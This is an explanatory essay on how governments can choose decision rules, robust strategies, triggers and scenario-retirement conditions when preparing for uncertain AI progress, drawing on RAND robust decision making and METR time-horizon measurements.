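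The sixth rule, expected value, uses an explicit probability pₛ for each scenario and chooses the option with the highest

Σₛ pₛ v(a, s)

The philosopher John Broome recommends this rule for climate policy, even when the probabilities are only best guesses. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that the best policy under one guess may be poor or even catastrophic under others that fit the evidence equally well.

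Choosing between the rules is hard. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) studies them by starting from axioms, basic requirements that a rule might have to meet. In the examples here, each of the first five rules fails a requirement that many people would think reasonable, such as taking large losses into account or ignoring options that nobody wants.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

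An official who has already seen the table can defend any of the three options. Maximax favors waiting, which the official can describe as making the most of an opportunity. Minimax regret favors Staged, which sounds prudent, and maximin favors Full, which sounds responsible. The numbers in all three arguments are correct, but the official could have chosen the policy first and then looked for a rule that favored it.

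If the rule is already fixed, the official can still get a different answer by changing which futures are included. Without the take-off column, the worst results are 4 for Wait, 7 for Staged and −1 for Full, so the maximin choice changes from Full to Staged. Minimax regret and equal weights both produce a tie between Wait and Staged. Only the maximax choice stays the same.

The government can prevent this by announcing the rule and the futures before anyone estimates the results. It should still publish which option would have won under each of the other rules. If several very different rules lead to the same option, people who dislike the official rule have less reason to object. Officials can also start by removing any option that scores lower than another option in every future. A programme that scored 6, 5 and −3 would score lower than Staged in all three futures, so officials could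 reject it without debating rules or probabilities.

### Break-even odds

The one-in-six threshold for full preparation in the earlier example was a break-even probability, the probability at which the best choice changes. The government can find similar thresholds for a take-off.

Suppose the advisers agree that if AI doesn't take off, there is a 70% chance that progress slows and a 30% chance that it continues. Call the chance of a take-off p. The expected results are then

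Wait: (1 − p)(0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4) − 20p = 8.2 − 28.2p

Staged: 7 − 9p

Full: 1.1 + 6.9p

Wait and Staged are equally good when 8.2 − 28.2p = 7 − 9p, so when p is about 6%. Staged and Full are equally good when p is about 37%. The government should therefore wait if the chance of a take-off is below 6%, prepare in stages if it is between 6% and 37%, and launch the full programme if it is higher.

Advisers who put the chance of a take-off at 10% and 30% should therefore both choose Staged. If one of them said 3%, the disagreement would affect the choice, but waiting by mistake could cost more than choosing Staged by mistake. If the government's best guess is 5%, waiting looks better than Staged by about £0.2 billion. But if the true chance is 20%, waiting is worse by £2.6 billion. A government with little confidence in its 5% estimate should therefore probably choose Staged anyway.

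The 70 to 30 split is also a guess, so the advisers should vary it. With a 50 to 50 split, Staged is best for any chance of a take-off up to 31%. With a 90 to 10 split, it is best from 12% to 42%. Staged is therefore best for every split between these two if the chance of a take-off is between 12% and 31%.

The break-even odds depend just as much on the results in the table. If waiting would cost £60 billion in a take-off instead of £20 billion, Wait would be the best option only if the chance of a take-off were below 2%. People who agree about the odds may still disagree about the −20, as the minister's advisers did about employers. Expected value also assumes that gains in one future can offset a loss in another. A government that could not recover from losing £20 billion should count that loss as more than 20. A table in pounds is probably the wrong tool for something like a permanent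 loss of control over AI.

### Robust decision making

With three options and three futures, officials can do these sums by hand. Real policies face many more uncertainties, and the people affected often want different things. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method for such cases at RAND, called robust decision making. Its aim is to find a policy with small regret across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by several different sets of values. The analysts:

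1. list the possible policies, the uncertainties and the measures of success, and build a computer model that connects them;
2. run the policies through hundreds or even millions of futures;
3. search for futures in which the most promising policy does badly, and work out what those futures have in common;
4. revise the policy to deal with those failures, and search again;
5. once they run out of time or ideas, ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

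Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this on the question of how to make economic growth environmentally sustainable over the twenty-first century. They started with 16 fixed policies that sped up the decline in pollution per unit of output in rich and poor countries by zero to four percentage points a year. All 16 failed badly on at least one of four measures of human welfare in a wide range of futures. Small speed-ups did too little when the economy grew much faster than technology cleaned it up, and large ones were needlessly expensive when the problem would mostly have gone away without them.

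The researchers then tried a policy called No Increase, which set a target for emissions in 2010 and adjusted its measures each year to meet it. This did better at first, but a computer search from 500 random starting points found a future in which cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past. In that future, governments stuck to the target anyway, and those countries' economies collapsed.

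The next version, Safety Valve, kept the target but relaxed it whenever the cost went above 1% of GDP. Another search found a future in which this policy also failed. In that future, people in poor countries were extremely vulnerable to pollution, their later governments gave no weight to health, and epidemics killed much of the population. Lempert and colleagues call this scenario perverse and say that people in a real exercise might discard it. That could be sensible, but discarding the futures in which a policy fails is also an easy way to protect a policy people already favour.

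Safety Valve had high regret in 51 of the 2,278 futures in the final test. The best alternative in those 51 was a policy with looser targets that it enforced at any cost. Lempert and colleagues calculated that each of the 51 futures would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others before the alternative became the better choice overall. Taking the multiple as ten, the combined chance of the 51 failures would be

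(51 × 10) ÷ (51 × 10 + 2,227) ≈ 19%

The combined chance is more useful to a decision-maker than the multiple, because the multiple depends on how many failures the sample included. If the sample had contained twice as many similar failures, the multiple would have been about five instead of ten, but the combined chance would still have been 19%. A minister can ask advisers whether the chance of both very costly clean-up and severe harm to health is anywhere near 19%.

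The study also shows why passing a few scenarios is weak evidence for a policy. An environmental group had used three scenarios to argue that the world needed a deep change in values to avoid the risk of social collapse. When Lempert and colleagues recreated the three in their model, the slight speed-up did well in all of them, including the one meant to end in collapse. The group could still have restored its argument by changing a few assumptions, because the same policy failed badly in futures that differed only slightly from the collapse scenario. Staged could have the same weakness, since the table tests it in only three futures.

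Finally, Lempert and colleagues asked others at RAND to think of surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. The suggestions were a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in a virtual world and cares about nothing familiar to us. The policy still did well, though each surprise was only a simple change to a simple model. The study was a demonstration, and the researchers say it was not detailed enough to support real policy recommendations.

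### How well is well enough?

A robust option has to do acceptably well in most or all of the futures considered, so someone has to decide what is acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the robust decision making literature on how small a "small regret" has to be. In the table, if the government accepts a regret of up to 10, Staged passes in all three futures and each other option passes in two. If it accepts a regret of up to 5, every option passes in two. If it requires a result of at least −1 in every future, only Full passes. An official who sets the threshold after seeing the results has as much freedom as one who picks the rule.

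Counting the futures in which each option is best requires no threshold, but adding a similar option can split the count. Mogensen and Thorstad explain this problem with an analogy to voting. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If someone adds a second combination with a larger subsidy, the 60% may split evenly between the two combinations, and the tax alone wins with 40%. If voters can approve of every option they find acceptable, most of the 60% will approve of both combinations and the split does no harm. Counting the futures in which an option is good enough avoids the problem in the same way.

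### Does the method hide probabilities?

Safety Valve did well in 2,227 of 2,278 futures, or 98%. This percentage would be its chance of success only if all the futures were equally likely. Critics therefore say that the method still relies on probabilities, which are hidden in the choice of futures.

Mogensen and Thorstad take this charge seriously. Anyone who prefers the option that is acceptable in more futures needs a way to measure "more", and that measure behaves like a probability distribution that treats all futures as equally likely. They point out that three operations researchers who proposed an early version of the robustness rule in 1972 acknowledged this openly. Their rule was the same as giving every future equal weight and scoring each result 1 if acceptable and 0 if not. It therefore shares the weakness of equal weights, which is that splitting one future into two changes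 the count.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial defence for analysts who count probability estimates instead of futures, for example by saying that a policy does acceptably well on most of the estimates that fit the evidence. Some philosophers think the evidence may not support any single estimate as correct. If so, the estimates aren't rival candidates for the truth, and a measure of how many there are isn't a probability. They aren't sure how many people this defence will persuade, and they say it doesn't help analysts who count futures, because exactly one future will happen, which makes the charge "harder to evade".

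The researchers in the sustainability study judged what was likely, much as Britain's health department did when it dropped two scenarios. They began the final test with 5,000 combinations of assumptions and threw out more than half because the resulting populations in 2050 looked implausible.

The choice of scenarios seems to change the decision in some cases but not in others. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, tested different sets of scenarios on an imaginary town that pollutes its lake. The choice of set greatly changed the policies' robustness scores but had little effect on their ranking. But they also describe an earlier study of airport planning, in which a fixed plan did better across a narrow range of future demand and a flexible plan did better across a wide range. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and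 robustness be scenario neutral?* compares four ways of choosing scenarios of future water conditions for the Colorado River Basin, including samples based on recent history, climate projections and reconstructions of the distant past. The four methods ranked the robustness of the basin's water users differently. A commentary on that work, *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020), says such analyses "may not be so neutral after all".

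The charge is therefore correct about the counts, and nobody should choose a policy because it passed in 98% of futures. The charge is much weaker against the rest of the method. A search that finds a future in which No Increase wrecks poor economies has found a real weakness, however many such futures the sample contains. The break-even calculation doesn't hide probabilities, since the decision-maker has to judge one. It still relies on equal weights within the group of failures and within the group of successes, so analysts should check that the 19% doesn't change much when they vary those weights. The search also can't find failures outside the range of futures that the analysts allowed.

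### A test on AI crises

The full method needs a model of AI's effects, which the British and OECD scenario sets lack. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) used human judgment instead in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a pilot study of what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI crises.

They began with a library of scenarios about four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats that involve AI, and cyber threats that involve AI. For each kind they chose three yes-or-no questions. For cyber threats, the questions were whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few actors had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations for each kind of crisis, so a full library would contain 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place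 and 29 in another. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers chose a more severe one.

They then listed 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, raters answered three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
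- Would the response fail without it?

They also scored its effectiveness (E) and its harmful side effects (X) from 1 to 3. The researchers compared five rules. Each one ranks capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they meet a condition:

| Rule | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| No-regret | Needed, at least partly effective (E ≥ 2), no severe side effects (X ≤ 2) |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis (E = 3), no severe side effects (X ≤ 2) |
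| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective (E ≥ 2), costs only money and effort (X = 1) |
| Load-bearing | At least partly effective (E ≥ 2), no substitute |
| Worst-case | Same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

(The first rule's name is only a label, since it doesn't calculate regret.)

Most of the rules gave similar rankings. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top almost every time. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this holds up in a larger study, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on its attitude to risk.

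However, four of the five rules count a capability as a success if it is at least partly effective, so some of their agreement comes from this shared standard. The fifth, decisive-only, is stricter and gave a very different ranking. Containing AI systems already in use came first, succeeding in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions succeeded in only 4%. A government therefore still has to decide whether it prefers capabilities that help somewhat in most crises or ones that can stop a few. None of the rules accounts for the cost of building a capability.

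The results are also very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of outside experts. Only seven scenarios threaten human existence, so a different rating in one of them could move a capability's worst-case score by 14 percentage points. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the specific ranking as tentative.

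Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the problem of hidden probabilities, writing that without explicit weights "library composition becomes the implicit weighting". They compared their library with the five British scenarios for 2030. Every crisis could happen in at least two of the five, but the library fits Take-Off much better than Slow Burn. A government that considers Slow Burn likely should therefore give less weight to the overall scores. They also publish separate scores for each kind of crisis, so someone who thinks cyber crises are twice as likely as the others can count those scores double and see whether the ranking changes.

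They also found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, which makes any ranking of single capabilities harder to use. If that is right, a government that funded the top three might be hardly better prepared for those scenarios than one that funded none. A government would do better to compare whole packages, such as the cheapest set of capabilities that covers an entire scenario, but it would need cost estimates to do so.

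Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments first name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check their existing contacts with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators. Neither step depends on the ranking, and both require so few resources that they would be worth taking even if a crisis were very unlikely.

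## Setting triggers and retiring outdated scenarios

A government that prepares in stages for AI taking over office work has to decide when to start each new stage. It can leave that decision to whoever is in power at the time, or it can specify in advance which events or thresholds would start a review or an action. Planners call these triggers.

### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger has an indicator, a threshold, an owner and an action. The minister could write that if fewer than 55% of a class of coding graduates have jobs six months after finishing, the head of her skills budget will stop enrolling students within 30 days and move the money to courses on managing AI. She picks 55% because her advisers expect those courses to place that share of their graduates. If a coding course places 60% of its graduates on average, a class of 400 has only about a 2% chance of falling below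 55%.

She has to fix all four parts before the figures arrive. Otherwise, if a class comes in at 52%, the college heads can argue that six months was too soon to judge, and someone who always wanted to close the courses can argue that 57% is close enough.

This trigger is slow. If a course lasts a year, the minister has to wait 18 months after a class enrolls to learn how its graduates did. She could see a fall in vacancies for junior programmers sooner, but vacancies also fall in ordinary recessions. She could start a review when vacancies fall, since an unnecessary review does little harm, but close the courses only on the basis of the graduates' own results.

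Break-even odds can help set the threshold. In the earlier table, the full programme became the best choice once the chance of a take-off passed 37%. To move from 20% to 37%, a government needs evidence that is about 2.4 times as likely to appear if a take-off is coming as if it isn't. An indicator that would look much the same either way doesn't help, even if experts watch it closely.

The threshold must also allow for the time the action takes. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's time horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. If the full programme takes a year to build and the government wants it ready when AI can do 80-hour projects, it has to start building when AI can do 8-hour ones, a point public models have already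 passed.

### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for governments: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind scenarios in which advanced AI is a long way off.

The software trigger is easier to measure, but a government would have to specify how long the project is and how often AI must succeed. Suppose it chooses 80 hours of work and a 50% success rate. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours at that rate, so on the current trend they would reach 80 in about May 2027. An 80% success rate would take longer. In spring 2026, METR's best figures were about 3 hours at 80% and at least 12 hours at 50%. If the ratio is still at least four to one, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to no more than about 7 hours at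 80%, and AI would not reach 80 hours at the higher rate until the end of 2027 or later.

The measurements are also noisy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks METR used before the November update. METR's Ajeya Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the threshold had been 40 hours, nobody could have known whether the model had crossed it.

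Trends are more reliable than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would move the date of crossing a threshold by only about four months, which a government could tolerate if its plan has some slack.

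A trigger based on a change in the doubling time of AI time horizons shouldn't assume that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trigger should leave out the years when AI time horizons were rising from 2 minutes to 30.

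Cotra's own forecast shows the risk of reacting to one reading. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. After the 12-hour result in February, she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though it comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so her guess may still prove too low for the old set. Even so, a ministry that rewrote its plans in March because of one noisy estimate would have had poor grounds. Requiring two readings reduces false alarms but adds a few months' delay, which is probably worthwhile before an expensive action but not before a cheap one.

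A bigger problem is that METR's tasks may not resemble the projects a government cares about. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR says that AI does worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own research. For September 2026, the projected horizon is 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That puts the internal figure at about 12 minutes.

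Part of this gap comes from the projection, whose 80% horizon is roughly as long as the 50% horizon METR found two months later. Researchers may also give AI their hardest problems, or problems that nobody could solve. But even 7 hours would be 35 times as long as 12 minutes. A trigger defined only in terms of "software projects" could therefore be met next spring on METR's tasks but years later on a company's real work. Officials could then choose whichever version supported what they already wanted to do, whether that was to act or to wait.

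### Measuring how much AI research is automated

The research trigger is closer to what worries people, because AI that speeds up its own development could leave governments very little time to respond. But "half of AI research" could mean half the hours, tasks or value. AI might write nearly all of a lab's code while people still choose every experiment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful.

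The companies hold most of the data. Sarma and colleagues expected, largely correctly, that competition and the risk of regulation would make them reluctant to share it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to the company and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

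Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion as AI capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work probably explained most of the speed-up. Suppose, very crudely, that it explained all of it, that AI does its share of the research instantly and that people do the rest as fast as before. The share that AI does would then be

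1 − 1 ÷ speed-up

A doubling implies exactly 50%, and the ends of the range imply 23% and 67%, so even with METR's access nobody could tell whether Anthropic had crossed RAND's threshold. A government that wants to use this trigger should probably restate it as a speed-up, and get a legal right to the figures first.

Both triggers also involve delays. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model, skips some models, and warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable ones. Officials then have to notice the result and meet. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. The current growth rate supports their view, since the time horizon grows tenfold between annual reviews but less than twofold between quarterly ones.

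Neither trigger is ideal for the minister. Sarma and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the action, basing security measures on what AI can do and workforce policies on what happens in the labour market. Her graduates' jobs depend on employers as well as on AI, so she should keep her own trigger and use RAND's as a reason to check it more often.

### If-then commitments

AI developers use the same device when they promise to add certain safeguards, or stop, if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. The indicator is a test of the model, and the threshold is a level of ability. The owner is usually the weak part, because the company that stands to lose from acting also runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the promise.

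Anthropic has changed some of its commitments, but one of its thresholds worked as a trigger should when the evidence is unclear. The Government Office for Science cites the company as evidence that AI systems crossed "critical thresholds" in 2025. Anthropic was more careful when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. It said it had not established that the model had passed its threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

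However, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for those safeguards days earlier, so it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the model. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic's argument for the second change was that a company that stops alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead. But this was just as true when Anthropic made the promise, so it could have included the exception from the start. A company that changes its threshold or its response as a model approaches that threshold is like an official who picks a decision rule after seeing the table. The new version may be better, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have chosen it if the model had been safer.

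One company's history can't show how often this happens, but it suggests a simple protection. The owner of a trigger should be able to change it at any time, with the change applying only from the next model or the next review. Someone else should judge whether the threshold has been reached. Ministers need the same limits, because the minister can rewrite her 55% as easily as a company can rewrite its policy.

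### How the OECD set has aged

Scenarios need triggers too, because some become impossible while people are still using them. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues, published in February 2026, describes AI's abilities using information up to October 2025. By then METR had measured GPT-5, one of the strongest models of the time, at 2 hours 17 minutes. The November 2026 figure of 27 hours is about twelve times as long.

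The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the multiple is approximate. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set that January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and the revised estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. Even if the GPT-5 figure were too low and the newer one too high, each by a factor of 2.3, the horizon would still have more than doubled.

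In the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, AI in 2030 can do about what it could when the paper was written. That can no longer happen unless AI gets worse. The rest of the scenario, in which unreliable AI does tasks that take people hours, is less outdated. METR's 27-hour figure doesn't rule it out, because the OECD's chart of its scenarios uses an 80% success rate. At that rate, today's figure is probably 7 hours or less, which is still "hours". The description may fit today's AI quite well on work without clear answers.

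Progress could also still stall at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the link between larger models and better performance is a pattern in past data, not a law. They also report a disputed view that AI works mainly by sophisticated memorisation, which would put a ceiling on what current methods can do. Another year of fast progress is evidence against a low ceiling, but it doesn't rule out a higher one. A government should therefore have a scenario in which AI in 2030 can do no more than it can in December 2026.

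The label "Progress Continues" is also out of date. In that scenario, AI does many month-long professional tasks in 2030. The paper drew on data in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach month-long software tasks at a 50% success rate in about September 2027, and at 80% some time in 2028. Other professional work may take longer, but a reader who plans for this scenario because its name suggests the current trend is now planning for a marked slowdown, at least in software.

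### How Britain redrew its set

The Government Office for Science warned in its first set of scenarios, from 2023, that some aspects "may also soon become dated", but did not publish them until April 2025. In one of the five, AI Disappoints, AI had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s and investors were looking for the next big thing. By early 2026, a department testing a policy against that scenario would have been preparing for AI less capable than what already existed.

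The office replaced the set in June 2026, citing much more capable AI, growth in investment and adoption, and a changed geopolitical situation. It rewrote all the evidence and added a table comparing the old scenarios with the new. The lowest capability score in the new set still means AI well beyond that of 2026. In both scenarios with that score, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days.

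Five months later METR reported 27 hours, more than three working days. The British scenarios also require AI that is more reliable than today's and can learn a little on the job, so the two slow scenarios haven't come true early. But their description of software is already close to the present, and they were supposed to last until 2030.

The redrawing also left a gap, because none of the nine scenarios has AI progress stopping at the end of 2026. The OECD's stall starts from too low a level, and neither of the British slowdowns starts before 2028. The OECD's Progress Slows may end up near the right level, but it describes AI that keeps improving. Someone who thinks AI companies are about to run out of money or ideas would have to write a new scenario.

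### Delay and alarm

An outdated scenario can change a decision without anyone mentioning it. When the advisers in the earlier example split their slow future into "stall" and "slow progress", the equal-weights rule led to the staged programme. Suppose the stall began at AI's October 2025 level, and so can no longer happen. If the advisers keep that scenario, the rule still leads to the staged programme, even though it would lead to the full programme without it.

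People who want to wait can also quote it. The college heads can still tell the minister that the OECD considers a stall plausible, and that statement is as accurate as it was in February 2026. She would see the problem with it only if she knew the paper's cut-off date and what METR has measured since.

People who want to raise the alarm can also use the same paper. In the OECD's Progress Slows scenario, AI in 2030 does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. A campaigner can cite the 27-hour result to claim that AI has reached that level four years early. That claim compares a result at a 50% success rate on tidy software tasks with a scenario that covers many kinds of work and uses an 80% success rate. An outdated scenario at the high end of a set supports alarm more directly, as RCP8.5 did when researchers kept treating it as the expected future.

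Without an agreed indicator, people can't agree on which way a scenario is wrong. In November 2026 Mowshowitz looked at how fast AI was progressing at Anthropic and concluded that events were several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Twelve days later Naam looked at the length of tasks AI completed inside OpenAI and Google and concluded that the same scenario had overstated that length more than a hundredfold. Both may have read their data correctly, but they tested different parts of the scenario, and each could choose which part to test after seeing the data.

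### Retiring a scenario

Authors can avoid much of this by publishing a review date and a failure condition with each scenario. For Progress Stalls, the condition might be that, at two reviews in a row, the best public model has an 80% time horizon more than four times that of the best model in October 2025. A fourfold increase is well above the 2.3-fold increase that errors in the human times could produce. METR would have to run the old and new models on the same tasks, so someone should make sure the old model stays available. METR left some models out of its January re-estimates because it could no longer access them.

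A quarterly check of a few indicators would take one official perhaps a day. If none has failed, the scenarios stay in use until their next full review, which for AI should probably happen at least once a year.

When an indicator fails, the authors need to ask which part of the scenario it has ruled out. If only the starting level is wrong, they can move the stall to the present and keep the reasons for it. If the reasons have failed too, they should drop the scenario. If they delete every stall that progress has overtaken, the set will eventually contain no slow future.

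This is a real danger because evidence can rule out slow scenarios sooner than fast ones. A year of rapid progress rules out a scenario in which progress should already have stalled. But Take-Off in the British set begins in 2029, so nothing that happens in 2027 can contradict it outright. A team that retires only what the data have ruled out will therefore keep removing slow scenarios. The authors could balance this by setting a condition for the fast scenarios too, such as the doubling time lengthening to more than a year by the end of 2028. A take-off would still be possible if that happened, but they should then move its date or explain why they haven't.

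The published reason for retiring a scenario can be short. It should give the condition for retirement, the measurement that met it, the date and what replaces the scenario. It should appear at the top of the old document, where anyone who finds that document through a search will see it. The old text should stay online so that people can check whether the authors applied their own condition.

When the authors retire a scenario, they should tell the teams that used it, so that each team can test its decision again without it. If the minister renewed her courses for five years partly because they did well in Progress Stalls, she should check whether they still pass when the stall starts from today's AI. If they don't, she has a reason to reopen the decision before the five years are up.
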